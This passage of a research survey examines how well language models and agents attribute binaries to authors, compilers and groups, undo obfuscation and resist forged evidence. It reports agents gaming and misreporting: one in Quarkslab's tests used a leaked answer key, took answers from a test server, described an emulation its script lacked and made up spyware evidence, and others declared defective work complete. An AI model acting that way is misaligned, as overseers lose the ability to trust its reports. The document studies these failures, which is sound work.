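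Most commercial software is written by teams, so attributing a whole file to one person is wrong however good the classifier is. Xiaozhu Meng, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin, instead attributed basic blocks, which are short runs of instructions with no branches. According to Ali and colleagues, he reached 52% accuracy on 831,000 blocks by 282 authors, all compiled with GCC at O2, which is impressive for such small pieces of code. Meng and Miller point out in *Binary Code Multi-Author Identification in Multi-Toolchain Scenarios* that earlier studies of this kind each used one toolchain. A real program may combine parts from several.

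The true author may also be missing from the list of suspects. Caliskan and colleagues tested their classifier on 900 programs by 100 people who were not in its training data, and it attributed every program to someone who was. Its confidence averaged 0.40 on these programs, compared with 0.49 when it confused two authors from the training data. An analyst can set the classifier to give no name below a certain confidence. With a threshold of about 0.72, it made the right decision for 90% of 1,800 programs, half of them by people outside the training data. But the team found that threshold using the same 1,800 programs, and an investigator might face a far higher proportion of programs by such people.

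The same team tried the method on 13 programs by four members of a hacker forum. It identified the three members who had enough samples and rejected the fourth member's program. This is encouraging, but four people are too few to establish an error rate. Errors matter more here than in a bill of materials because a wrong name can put an innocent person under suspicion. Even a correct identification can do harm if it exposes a developer who had good reason to stay anonymous.

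### Language models on source code

Researchers have tested language models directly on identifying authorship, but with source code rather than binaries. In *I Can Find You in Seconds!*, Choi, Tan and colleagues (2025) gave eight models pairs of C++ contest programs and asked whether one person had written both. Half of the 200 pairs shared an author, and the two programs in each pair solved different problems. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro each got about 89% right with their best prompts, without any training for the task. GPT-3.5 recognised only 7 or 8 of the 100 pairs by the same author. Given how much GPT-4o improved on GPT-3.5, current models, which are two years newer, would probably do better still.

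The team then gave the two best models a program and samples from three to ten candidates. In half the cases none of the candidates had written the program, and the prompt allowed the answer "none". On Java programs, with ten candidates and one sample from each, GPT-4o found the right author in 98 of 100 cases. When the author was absent, it wrongly named a candidate in 85 of 100, an error that a test without such cases would have missed. Gemini found the author 88 times and wrongly named a candidate 46 times. With more samples, GPT-4o still named a wrong candidate in more than 80% of the cases where the author was absent.

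For larger groups, Choi and colleagues ran a knockout tournament. The model picked the most similar author from each group of 12, then repeated the process with the winners until one remained. The test used GitHub code written between May and October 2024, which was after the models' training data ended, as far as anyone outside the companies knew. With one sample per candidate, GPT-4o picked the right author 66% of the time from 500 C++ programmers and 69% from 686 Java programmers. Gemini scored 65% and 50%. Each search cost about $1.60.

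These results are strong for so little evidence, but the tournament always produces a name, so it would name the wrong person if the author weren't among the 500. The selection rules also seem to allow the unknown file and the sample to come from the same project. If they did, the model could have matched the project's subject matter as well as the author's style.

Choi and colleagues also used software that rewrites a program in another person's style. They describe the models as fairly robust to it, but their figures don't support much confidence in that. GPT-4o's best accuracy was 65.5%, or 70% when told that some code might be disguised, in a test where guessing would score 50%. With the same prompt, it recognised 94 of 100 same-author pairs when the code was unaltered and at most 56 when one program was disguised. This matters for malware because its authors may plant false clues about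 who wrote it.

### No comparable test on binaries

No published study seems to have asked a frontier model who wrote a binary, stripped or not. The scores on source code can't replace such a study. The more detailed prompts in Choi and colleagues' study told the models to examine indentation, comments, brackets and variable names, and a stripped binary has none of these. A decompiler adds its own layout and placeholder names, which reveal nothing about the author. The models may also have used a programmer's deeper habits, but the study didn't test the models with the surface features removed.

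The older classifiers give some idea of what would be left, since they identified authors from the frequencies of thousands of short instruction sequences and small graph patterns. A language model is unlikely to detect these frequencies from a few decompiled functions. An agent could write a script to count them or run an existing classifier, but someone would still have to collect binaries known to be by each suspect, all built with the right toolchain.

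An agent would probably be more useful for finding traces that identify a person directly. The user names in Ali and colleagues' binaries spoiled a test of style, but they would help an investigator. A folder path, a signature in a message or a reused piece of unusual code could also link two files, and current agents are good at searching for these traces. A test would need to score them separately from style, because a developer can remove or fake a user name much more easily than a habit of writing small functions.

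### From a programmer to a group

Work on malware uses "attribution" more loosely. In *LCC-LLM*, Pedraza Pohlenz, Hadi and colleagues (2026) use it for assigning malware to a family of related programs, explaining what it does and identifying its suspicious code. They built a dataset from about 34,000 Windows programs and trained two open-weight models on it. Across 43 kinds of task, the answers had an average semantic similarity of 0.634 to the reference answers. This score measures how close two texts are in meaning, not the share of correct answers. The study doesn't test whether the models could name a programmer, but it warns that general-purpose models make unsupported claims about malware families, which could mislead the people responding to an attack.

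A family label says little about authorship by itself. Criminals sell, leak and copy malware, so one family can pass through many hands.

*Identifying Adversary Tactics and Techniques in Malware Binaries with an LLM Agent* (Xuan and Xu, 2026) comes closer to the question of who was responsible. Its agent, TTPDetect, examines stripped malware for known attack techniques, such as particular ways of stealing passwords or surviving a restart. On real samples, 87% of the techniques it reported were correct. Where experts had written a report on the malware, the agent found 86% of the techniques they listed, plus an average of 10.5 per sample that they hadn't listed.

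Analysts compare such techniques with the known habits of attack groups, so the agent could save them a lot of work. But this is indirect evidence about attribution, because many groups use the same techniques, and Xuan and Xu scored the agent on recognising techniques rather than on naming the group behind them.

Group attribution also draws on evidence outside the program's style. *High-Precision APT Malware Attribution with Out-of-Scope Resilience* (2026) cites earlier systems that use system calls, other records of what malware does when it runs, and written intelligence reports. An APT, or advanced persistent threat, is a skilled group that stays inside its targets for a long time. Caliskan and colleagues mention an effort to link malware through features such as its control servers and how it sends out stolen data. Analysts had to extract many of these features by hand, but agents might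 now be able to do much of that work.

Attributions are also hard to verify. A contest publishes its entrants' names, but malware authors rarely admit authorship, and researchers who lack reliable labels often group similar samples instead. Caliskan and colleagues thought style alone was unlikely to provide a "smoking gun" for malware, though it could add to other evidence. Nothing published since on language models seems to change that.

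### When a model wrote the code

All of these methods assume that a person's habits shaped the code, which is true less often as language models write more software. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) divides the subject into five tasks: identifying a human author, inferring the author's characteristics, telling human-written code from model-written code, detecting code that a human and a model wrote together, and identifying which model wrote the code.

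Researchers have so far had success identifying which model wrote a piece of source code. The same paper reports up to 97.56% accuracy in distinguishing two models from the same family. *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (2025) cites a study that was 94.5% accurate at identifying which of five leading models had written a piece of C code. Researchers can collect as many samples as they like from a model, which they can't do with a human author.

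These questions have a short, fixed list of possible answers, however, and the number of models keeps growing. *AICD Bench* (2026) argues that naming the exact model is becoming impractical and asks for the model's family instead. *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* warns that models' styles may converge as they train on each other's output.

There is less work on what remains after compilation. *GoCoMA* (2026) combines source code with an image made from a low-level binary form of the program that is produced before the executable. It therefore uses source code that an investigator with only a stripped binary doesn't have.

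Even knowing for certain which model wrote a program would rarely identify a suspect, because millions of people may use the same model. No published study seems to have measured how well anyone can identify the people behind software that a model largely wrote. *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* lists joint authorship and the attribution of malware to its makers among the problems for future research.

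The likely effects are still guesses, because nobody has tested them on binaries. Two strangers who use the same model might write code that looks like one person's work, and a programmer who switches models might be mistaken for two people. Code that a suspect wrote by hand years ago might no longer resemble what they release today. Letting a model rewrite finished code could also unintentionally remove some of a programmer's recognisable habits. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Obscure Code Stylometry* (2026) studies that effect as a deliberate disguise, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

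Some human choices would probably survive, such as what the program does, how its parts fit together and which servers it contacts. These choices are closer to the evidence analysts already use to identify groups than to the instruction patterns that Rosenblum and colleagues counted.

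## Protected binaries and forged evidence

Most of the binaries described so far came from people who weren't trying to mislead an analyst, but malware authors often are, and so are some companies that want to protect their code. Obfuscation hides or destroys the traces that fingerprinting needs, so the right answer is often "unknown". Forgery adds clear but false traces, which are more likely to produce a confident wrong answer. One file can contain both, and a model that handles obfuscation well may still misidentify a file with forged traces.

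### How models cope with obfuscated code

In early 2025, models could undo some simple obfuscation but not combinations of methods. In *Deconstructing Obfuscation*, Tkachenko, Suskevic and Adolphi (2025) built five binaries from one 15-line C function. One was unprotected, and three used a single method each: bogus control flow, which adds branches that never run; control-flow flattening, which routes every step through a central dispatcher; and instruction substitution, which swaps simple instructions for longer equivalents. The fifth used all three. The researchers, who work at the software-protection company Promon, gave the disassembled code to eight commercial models and graded how much human help each needed.

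Claude 3.7 Sonnet handled bogus control flow without help, and GPT-4.5, o1 and Grok 3 handled flattening without help. Instruction substitution was harder, and even Claude needed some help. Every model failed on the fifth binary. Some mistakes were basic. For example, GPT-4o mistook a fake branch for a real one because it didn't recognize that the product of two consecutive whole numbers is always even. The test used only one function, which isn't enough to estimate a success rate. That function came from a published walkthrough of the same protections, which the models may have seen in training.

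*Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) introduced a much larger test, BinDeObfBench, based on 2,092 short C and C++ programs. It combines up to six obfuscation methods and samples 500 functions for each configuration. The nine models tested, including GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, are all well behind current models. They received decompiled code and had to rewrite it clearly.

The test's main score measures how close the rewritten code is in meaning to the unobfuscated version. It combines the similarity of their embeddings with the overlap in features such as function calls and return values, so a score of 70% doesn't mean 70% of the functions were correct. ChatDEOB, a small model trained to undo obfuscation, scored 78.2% on code obfuscated with one method and 58.3% on code obfuscated with all six. DeepSeek-R1, which had no such training, scored 62.9% with all six.

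Those scores look less impressive when compared with the score of the unprocessed obfuscated code. In one comparison, that code scored 71.7%, while DeepSeek-R1's version scored 69.7% and CodeLlama's 68.2%, so both models had moved slightly away from the original meaning. Yet their versions were far easier to read, and an automatic estimate of reading effort fell by about two thirds. An analyst might well trust the tidier code more, although it was no more accurate. The study doesn't report costs.

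Agents with tools can do more. For Elastic Security Labs' *The Cost of Understanding* (2026), researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 22 versions of a small password program, 21 of them protected with an academic obfuscator called Tigress. The model could examine each file in IDA Pro but couldn't run it, and a second copy of Opus stopped runs that seemed stuck. Two runs hung. Opus found the password in eight of the other 20:

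| Protection | Solved | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 1 | $0.43 |
| One method | 4 of 6 | $0.47 to about $6 |
| Two methods | 3 of 6 | $1.08 to about $5 |
| Heavier combinations | 0 of 7 | About $2 to $6 |

Successful runs cost $2.39 on average and failed ones $4.83. The researchers rebuilt six of the solved versions with the obfuscator's most aggressive settings, and Opus solved all six again, at up to 4.5 times the earlier cost. The two individual methods that defeated Opus both generate the program's machine code only while the program runs, so a model that could only read the file had no access to that code.

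Elastic's researchers think a larger budget and some guidance might have turned some of the failures into successes. Newer models have already done much better. On SRE-Bench, where agents could run the programs, protection barely lowered GPT-6 Astra's score.

### Right answers without the analysis

Quarkslab, a security company that develops obfuscation, ran an experiment in 2026 after a customer told it that language models had made obfuscation pointless. It gave Claude Code a series of stripped ARM binaries with increasing protection and asked it to recover the text hidden inside. Most sessions used Opus 4.6, and later ones used Opus 5. One of the two main programs contained three pieces of text, and the other contained six encrypted pieces. The agent had 80 minutes, and recovering text from protected code took about 45 minutes on average. Quarkslab gives no success rate or dollar cost,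 so its results can't be compared directly with Elastic's.

The agent found the routine that decoded the text and extracted or ran the part it needed. It left the rest of the code obfuscated and never undid a protection.

Quarkslab reports that someone had left the answer key in one of the workspaces. The agent found it, returned the correct text and described a decryption it had never carried out. In a follow-up experiment with an Android app, the agent gave up on the app's code and took the information it needed from the test server, which was running on the same machine.

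Some of the agent's scripts also misrepresented its work. Quarkslab had asked for a program that would extract the text from the binary. The agent described one script as using emulation, but the script contained no emulator and only printed the answer. The agent had solved that task properly by another method. In other sessions it had done no real analysis of the protected program, and sometimes it reused an answer from a similar earlier task. Its reports sounded equally confident whether or not it had solved the task properly.

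A fingerprinting test could go wrong in the same way. An agent might find the right compiler's name in a build file in the test folder, then report that it identified the compiler by carefully studying the binary's instructions. Researchers would have to read the log of its tool calls to find out how it got the answer.

### Recovering behaviour without the original traces

These experiments tested whether models could recover what a program does or the text hidden in it. Success at either can reveal little about how the program was built, because many sequences of instructions do the same thing. If obfuscation has replaced the instructions that compiler classifiers count, working out what the new ones calculate doesn't recover the originals.

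BinDeObfBench offers some evidence for this. As obfuscation increased, the wording of the rewritten code quickly became less like the original's, while its meaning changed less. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* calls this "functional reconstruction", in which the model writes a new function that does roughly the same job. Any style in that function probably reflects the model's habits more than the original programmer's, so it would be a mistake to use it for authorship attribution.

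The traces that survive obfuscation depend partly on when it was applied. Some tools, including Tigress, rewrite the source code before compilation. The compiler then translates the altered source as usual, so its traces may survive even if many of the author's habits don't. Other tools work inside the compiler or on the finished binary, where they can also disturb the patterns that identify the toolchain. Virtualisation translates code into instructions for an invented processor and adds an interpreter to run them, so a compiler classifier would mostly be examining the interpreter.

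Encryption can destroy less evidence, because an encrypted program may have to restore its original instructions before running them. An agent that observed the restored instructions could in principle recover the compiler's traces as well as the program's behaviour. Behaviour alone can help identify libraries. An agent that finds zlib's compression method in a protected function has good reason to suspect zlib or a compatible library.

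An analyst might want to identify the obfuscator, since it is part of the toolchain. BinDeObfBench seems to offer only weak evidence that a model could do this. It used GPT-4o to check whether each obfuscation method had changed the code, and GPT-4o agreed with human experts on 95.2% of 500 functions. But GPT-4o was given the original code and the name of the method. Answering "yes" every time would also have scored 97.8%, because the experts judged that 489 of the 500 functions were properly obfuscated.

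### A compiler record copied from another group

An author's style seems easier to hide than to forge. In *Adversarial Binaries for Authorship Identification*, Meng, Miller and Jha (2018) automatically altered programs to fool classifiers built with Caliskan and colleagues' method, without breaking the programs. They hid the real author in 96% of attempts but imitated a chosen programmer in only 46%. These are worst-case figures, since the researchers assumed that the attacker knew exactly how the classifier worked.

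A record of the compiler is easier to forge because it is data the program doesn't need. The best-known example is Olympic Destroyer, malware that hit the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang in February 2018. It shut down display screens and Wi-Fi before the opening ceremony and took the Games' website offline, so visitors couldn't print their tickets.

*OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry* (2018), published on Securelist, the research site of the security company Kaspersky, describes how investigators and journalists soon suspected several countries. The company Intezer reported links to Chinese groups. Others saw similarities to the code of Lazarus, a group widely believed to be North Korean. The *Washington Post* cited unnamed US officials who blamed Russian military spies.

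Kaspersky then found seemingly decisive evidence in the malware's Rich header, the record of build tools that Microsoft's linker leaves in Windows programs. The header in the component that destroyed files exactly matched the one in known Lazarus malware, and no other file known to Kaspersky, clean or malicious, had the same header.

Some Kaspersky researchers were still doubtful because the attack didn't fit Lazarus. The group protected parts of its malware with passwords of more than 30 characters, while Olympic Destroyer used "123". A North Korean attack also seemed unlikely because Kim Jong-un's sister was at the opening ceremony.

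So they compared the header with the program's code. In a separate technical analysis, Securelist explains that the header was typical of Visual Studio 6, a Microsoft toolset from the 1990s. But the file referred to a Windows component that didn't exist when that version came out, and its start-up code came from Visual Studio 2010. The researchers built nearly identical code with Visual Studio 2010 and got a completely different header. They concluded that the attackers had copied the original header from a Lazarus file. Dark Reading's *Olympic Destroyer's 'False Flag' Changes the Game* credits the discovery to Igor Soumenkov, a researcher at Kaspersky.

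A second copy of the file-destroying program supported this conclusion. According to its timestamp, the attackers had compiled it less than two hours after the attack, and its header appeared to be genuine. Kaspersky thinks the attackers were in a hurry and forgot to replace the header.

The case is a good reason to identify a compiler from its instructions even when the file already names one, so that the two can be compared. The comparison exposes a forgery only if they disagree. Here it didn't reveal who the attackers were, because Visual Studio 2010 was a common tool. Kaspersky left their identity open in March 2018. CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, a case summary from a NATO-accredited research centre, cites a British government statement of October 2020 that blamed Russia.

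### Forged evidence given to language models

Researchers have so far used forged evidence only to test whether models recognise malware or understand what a program can do. No published test seems to have asked a model to identify a program's compiler, libraries or author after planting false signs of them.

The closest study is *ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026), which gave malware the false identity of a legitimate security product, including false build details, without changing what the malware did. In the Linux files, these details replaced the text in the section that usually names the compiler. The models received information extracted from each file and had to judge whether the file was malicious.

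Before the change, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly called 35 of 50 Windows files malicious. Afterwards, it called 30 of those 35 harmless. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 called none of the 35 harmless, but gave 71.4% and 42.9% of them a verdict milder than "malicious". These percentages overstate the effect, at least for GPT-5.5 Pro, which had rated some of the files only "suspicious" before the change. On 40 Linux files, where the false identity was less plausible, Gemini called 16 harmless. The other two models again called none harmless, and gave milder verdicts on fewer than 10%.

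Adding a warning to the prompt helped, but not enough. When told to treat a file's statements about itself as unverified, Gemini called 15 of the 35 Windows files harmless, compared with 29 in a parallel run without the warning. Choi, Jung and colleagues recommend having software check such statements separately, for example by verifying a digital signature, and tell the model which ones are confirmed.

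Elastic's researchers also planted false clues. Traces of the wrong encryption method slightly raised Opus 4.6's costs but didn't mislead it, and it seems to have ignored false descriptions in another program's text. But a more elaborate decoy fooled it. The researchers hid the password check inside a program that appeared only to encrypt text with libgcrypt, a real open-source library. Opus believed that was all the program did and looked no further. Even when told that something was hidden there, it noticed only minor oddities, at a cost of $5.20. Naming libgcrypt as a component would still have been correct. The researchers had also made the program's copy of libgcrypt look like a newer release than it was, but they don't report whether Opus repeated the false version.

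A clue can mislead a model even if nobody meant it to. One of Quarkslab's file names contained "sh2", short for "string hider, version 2". The agent mistook it for the SH-2, a Hitachi processor from the 1990s, and spent time looking for code to decode that processor's instructions. In other sessions it concluded that the company's anti-tampering checks were spyware, and sometimes made up evidence for this.

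Agents can also mistake one false clue for several. In *When Binaries Talk Back* (2026), Santos-Grueiro planted false signs of capabilities in harmless programs. Two models then wrote reports using output from Ghidra, angr and an interface to radare2. An automatic checker accepted a claim if enough evidence supported it. It accepted the false claim in all 32 reports that combined the tools, because it counted each tool's output about the same planted clue as separate evidence. Once the checker grouped evidence by its original source, it rejected all 32 false claims and still accepted all 32 true claims used for comparison.

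The same error could easily occur in fingerprinting. If someone plants a false version number in a binary, a text search and a decompiler will both find it, and an agent may treat the second result as confirming the first. RelicBOM's final check, which relies on text, would probably accept the number too.

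## How much expert guidance models still need

A person can help a model by framing the task, setting up the tools, steering the analysis or checking the answer. No published study seems to have measured how much any of these helps with fingerprinting. The evidence comes from contest puzzles, malware investigations and attempts to rebuild programs, so it is indirect.

### Framing the task

In a September 2026 study, Benkraouda and colleagues varied the instructions they gave nine Claude and GPT-5 models and kept the tools the same. The models attempted 88 security contest challenges, 27 from picoCTF, which is for school students, and 61 from the harder NYU-CTF. In each challenge, the agent had to recover a secret piece of text, called a flag, from a program.

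Counting flags shows how often agents fail but not where, so the team's diagnostic method, Reveree, tracks each run through eight stages. The agent identifies the file type, exposes the program's structure with a disassembler or decompiler, and works out how control moves through the code. It then finds the main algorithm, names it, works out what a correct input must look like, writes a script to find one, and produces the flag. Fixed rules decide whether the agent reached a stage when the tool calls are enough to tell. Otherwise, a second language model reads the log, with the flag and the outcome removed, and must quote evidence for every stage it credits. One of the researchers labelled 15 runs by hand and agreed with 94% of the decisions.

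On NYU-CTF, failed runs did about as well as successful ones until the agent had to identify the algorithm, which 76% of successful runs and 46% of failed runs did. The gap was just as wide for working out the conditions on the input (49% and 19%). Failed agents repeated commands and reread the same code, while successful ones moved on to writing a script. The same weakness could affect library identification. However, the newest models in the study were Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, and later models have done far better on SRE-Bench.

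The team then tried three other prompts on four of the models. ReAct tells the agent to write out its reasoning before each action. Reflexion has it criticise a failed attempt and use the criticism in the next one. The third prompt, a ledger, asks for a running list of established facts and open hypotheses. On picoCTF the choice of prompt changed the average success rate by less than three percentage points. It mattered more on NYU-CTF:

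| Model | Standard prompt | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.3% | 55.2% (Reflexion and ledger) |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 46.6% (ReAct) |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.9% | 45.8% (ReAct) |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 27.6% | 36.2% (ReAct) |

These gains are probably slightly overstated, because each model had one attempt per challenge and the last column picks the best of three results. The ledger lowered the scores of GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. Still, the prompts contain no reverse-engineering knowledge, so writing them doesn't require an expert. Reflexion depends on the agent finding out that it has failed. Contests provide that feedback by automatically rejecting wrong flags, but fingerprinting has no similar check for a wrong compiler name.

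Extra resources helped less. Raising the budget from $3 to $5 per challenge solved 14% of the challenges Opus 4.7 had failed and 10% of those GPT-5 had failed. Telling Codex to persist solved 10% to 15% of its failed challenges, and the agents might have solved some of these on a plain second attempt anyway. Benkraouda and colleagues conclude that the models failed because they lacked competence, not because they ran out of money. An extra $2 is a weak test of that, since most models on SRE-Bench cost well over $10 per binary. More reasoning effort didn't reliably help. It lowered Opus 4.7's score from 51.7% to 44.8%, although it greatly raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on SRE-Bench.

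Even a challenge's title can help a model solve it, and an investigator with an unknown file has no title to provide. Researchers renamed NYU-CTF challenges that a model had already solved and ran them again. Opus 4.7 failed about 8% of them, Codex 19% and GPT-5 30%. Some of these failures were probably due to ordinary variation between runs.

Practitioners often supply much more than a title. Many write skills, which are files of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of job. In *LLM assisted reverse engineering*, ioma8 (2026) describes pointing an agent at a binary with a personal set of skills, after which the rest "usually takes care of itself". The agent first identifies the file's type, platform and build, which is a simple kind of fingerprinting. ioma8 mostly uses DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which did poorly on SRE-Bench, so either ioma8's binaries are much easier than the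 benchmark's or the skills and ioma8's two decades of hacking experience contribute a lot.

AGID (2026), Italy's digital agency, similarly reports that GPT-5.4 reconstructed a complete chain of malware stages on its own and identified the type of malware. The model used a skill that the agency's incident-response team had written for the purpose.

Providing documents is another way to frame a task. Zorz (2026), in *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack*, reports that the security company Intezer used AI to rebuild source code for Slack, Apple's Finder and a backdoor from the espionage group Turla. Its researchers worked from the shipped binaries and vendors' documents. A working added feature would show that the researchers understood the parts of Slack it depends on, but the rest of the rebuilt code could differ from the original. They knew which programs they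 were rebuilding, so the work didn't test whether AI could identify them. Intezer sells automated security analysis, so it has a commercial interest in showing what such tools can do.

### Setting up the tools

Tools need the least expert help of the four. The project that connects coding agents to Ghidra, IDA and Hopper has more than 200,000 stars on GitHub, according to InfoQ, so many people without a reverse-engineering background have probably come across it. Tool errors ended only 4% of the 852 failed runs in Benkraouda and colleagues' study, although the agents had a ready-made toolset.

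Choosing tools may take more knowledge than installing them. Ghidra is an obvious choice for any binary. A trained compiler classifier or a database of known libraries is less obvious, and the user has to know which compilers or libraries it leaves out. A person should also isolate malware from other systems rather than leave that to the agent.

### Steering the analysis

*Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, presented at the security conference NDSS in February 2026) is the most detailed study of people steering a model. The participants were 24 self-described experts, with an average of six years of experience, and 24 novices, with an average of two. Everyone analysed two programs of about 450 lines. One imitated a server with its own protocol, and the other was an encrypted file manager. Each person could use a language model for one of them, chosen at random.

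Participants could read the programs in IDA Pro but couldn't run them. They could right-click a function and ask the model to summarise it, rename it or its variables, identify a known algorithm, explain a library call or look for vulnerabilities. They also had a chat box. The researchers wrote the prompts for the right-click features, and participants decided which function to ask about and what to do with the answer.

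Afterwards, participants explained in writing how an attacker could read a protected file, and two researchers scored each explanation from 0 to 8. Without a model, experts averaged 4.79 and novices 3.12. The main measure was the score divided by the minutes spent. With a model, the experts' rate hardly changed, while the novices' rose by 98% and no longer differed significantly from the experts'.

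The 98% improvement is uncertain. It measures speed as well as understanding, so a novice who gave up earlier with the same score would count as having improved. The paper also gives two different averages for novices without a model, 0.04 and 0.06 points per minute. With a model they averaged 0.07, which is close to double only if the lower figure is right. With 24 people in each group, the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that novices had caught up.

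The experts' average stayed flat because gains on some functions offset losses on others. With a model, they finished four functions that implement standard algorithms, such as Base64 decoding, more than twice as fast, but they took at least three times as long on two custom functions. Basque and colleagues suggest that experts leave routine recognition to the model and spend their time on the unusual code.

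The result most relevant to fingerprinting is that the models correctly named the 13 functions that implemented known algorithms 85% of the time, compared with 66% for people. On the other 37 functions, the models scored 57% and people 65%, a difference that could easily be chance. Even these older models were therefore good at recognising standard code when a person showed them the right function. But recognising an algorithm doesn't identify the library it came from, since many libraries implement the same algorithms, such as Base64.

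Models also misled people. Three participants reported a nonexistent buffer overflow, a common type of security flaw, after a model suggested it. Each spent more than three times the average time on the function where it was supposed to be. The researchers say false suggestions like these harmed some of the experts too, and people who asked the model for vulnerabilities more often tended to score lower. But people without a model wrote ten of the 20 explanations that contained a misunderstanding.

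The ten fastest learners asked the model about 1.7 questions per function, and the ten slowest asked 3.4. Nearly all of the fastest asked their questions on their first visit to a function and didn't ask more later. Others may not be able to copy this, because people who are stuck will ask again. Names that participants wrote were associated with higher scores, but names that the model inserted were not.

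The sessions took place in 2024 and 2025. Participants could use GPT-4o (the default), GPT-4o mini, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini Pro, which are about two years behind today's best models. None worked as an agent in the study. A current agent can choose the functions, rename them and test its ideas without a person starting each step, so the small benefit to experts is weak evidence of how much GPT-6 Astra would help them. The warning about invented flaws is probably still relevant, since agents in early 2026 were still reporting backdoors in clean programs.

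### How far a model can steer itself

SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, tested a much longer task. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade and Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro published the results on 22 July 2026 as *Sol Searching*, and Red Sky Alliance's *Beyond Vulnerability Discovery* reproduces their account. The task involved fast16, Windows malware from 2005 that sabotages engineering software used to model nuclear weapons. SentinelOne had already investigated the malware.

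Earlier models had failed to do this alone. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and three others concluded at best that fast16 was a rootkit, malware that hides itself, which was also most human analysts' first impression. But with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, a less experienced person steering the models did in eight to ten hours what had taken an expert, Vitaly Kamluk, three weeks. That comparison may overstate how much the models helped, because Kamluk's results could have told the second person what to look for.

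For the new test, the analysts wrote their method down as a skill and gave it to each model, along with the malware, IDA Pro, a clean analysis database, report templates and a workspace without internet access. The model had to annotate the database and get it approved before explaining how the malware worked. It then received new evidence in stages. In the second stage it got an installer for LS-DYNA, the engineering program that fast16 targets, and in later stages it got other candidate programs, published research on fast16 and examples of good reports.

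All three runs of GPT-5.6 Sol completed the eight stages. GPT-5.5 sometimes worked continuously for a day or two but never finished the first stage. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 got further but repeatedly declared work ready despite visible defects. SentinelOne's *AI vs AI* (2026), the announcement of a September webinar, says that two of six model families completed the test. SentinelOne presumably tested the second after July.

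In one run, Sol made a mistake that could easily occur in fingerprinting. Fast16 contains 101 rules that recognise byte patterns in a program and change the code there. Sol tried the rules on a larger collection of software and found that some also matched MOHID and PKPM, two applications with a similar Fortran background. It proposed that fast16 might be a general compatibility component and not a weapon.

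Sol then checked whether the matches added up to a meaningful series of changes. They did in LS-DYNA, but in the other two programs they were scattered fragments, many of them from generic compiler-generated code. Sol withdrew its theory, kept the measurements, and labelled the idea as rejected so that later stages wouldn't build on it. The analysts had noticed the same matches in their own investigation and thought Sol's reasons for dismissing them were better than their own.

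This is impressive, but Sol had more help than the story suggests. According to the post, Sol chose the deciding test itself, though the analysts had made MOHID and PKPM a stage of the benchmark to see whether a model would read too much into them. They also write that "operator involvement was consequential throughout" and that people pointed out important blind spots. Their findings on fast16 had been public since April, so Sol may have been trained on some of them, although it would have been less likely to propose the wrong theory if it were simply repeating the answer.

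The test covers one piece of malware and only a few runs per model, and a company that sells AI-based security products designed and judged it. It is still the best published evidence that a model can keep a long investigation focused with little guidance.

### Checking the answer

Sol also marked work as clean or complete before a later review found serious problems. The webinar announcement mentions one case in which automated checks reported "no failures" for a wrong conclusion. The analysts kept the final decision on what to publish. Brownie2019's *Nuclear-Sabotage Malware Benchmark Trips Up Most Frontier AI Models*, a forum copy of a news report, quotes the analysts' view that "senior reverse engineers remain essential".

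The checker has to know what would prove the claim. *Veritas* (Zheng, Jana and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can have every relevant fact about a program and still not know which ones its conclusion depends on. The paper is about vulnerabilities, but anyone deciding whether a copyright line proves that zlib is present faces the same problem.

The Black Hat talk abstract *Pay Attention to the Clue* (2025) argues that malware analysts, who have no answer key, must trace every step the model took. Many people don't do this. In G DATA's *Use of LLMs for Malware Analysis* (2026), an analyst describes convincing AI-written reports that won praise online despite being full of mistakes. Some security researchers told the analyst that they paste obfuscated code into a chatbot and treat the result as fact, though they know it probably contains made-up details.

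Software can do part of the checking that an expert would otherwise do. The developer of *Reverify*, a tool that compares a model's claims with the bytes in the file, tested it on 71 Windows system files. The textbook answer about how a function begins was wrong for 97% of them, and the tool caught every error. Compilers begin functions in different ways, so a model that relies on the textbook pattern could also misidentify the compiler. These are the developer's own figures, and they concern a claim that the bytes can settle, unlike many claims about a compiler's version.

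Comparing several tools is another option. Red Sky Alliance's *Automated LLM Malware Analysis* reproduces a description of an earlier SentinelLABS system in which each reverse-engineering tool has its own agent. The system weighs their findings before a separate agent writes the report. This should catch a fault in a single tool, but it won't catch a planted clue that all the tools read from the same place, as in Santos-Grueiro's test. RelicBOM's fixed check has a similar limit.

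### Can an agent work alone?

*Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026) argues that vendors can no longer count on compiled code to keep their methods private, because agents have made the labour of reverse engineering much cheaper. GPT-6 Astra's results on SRE-Bench support this, as does Microsoft's *Ire identifies another LOTUSLITE specimen*, which describes running the company's malware-classification agent, Project Ire, on a Windows backdoor. Working without human interaction, the agent produced a function-by-function report on the program's behaviour that agreed with an analysis the security company Acronis had already published.

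On the other side, Basque and colleagues conclude that interpreting a model's results still takes expertise, and the fast16 analysts agree. The two camps are partly talking about different kinds of help. In all of these cases, people had set up the tools. They supplied the rest in very different amounts:

| Case | Framing | Steering | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basque and colleagues | Ready-made prompts | Participants chose every function | Participants, then two graders |
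| Benkraouda and colleagues | Title and description of the challenge | None | Automatic check of the flag |
| SRE-Bench | Description of six tasks | None | Automatic grader |
| fast16 | Written method, templates, evidence in stages | Analysts stepped in at important points | Analysts |
| Microsoft | Request for a verdict | None | Comparison with Acronis's analysis |

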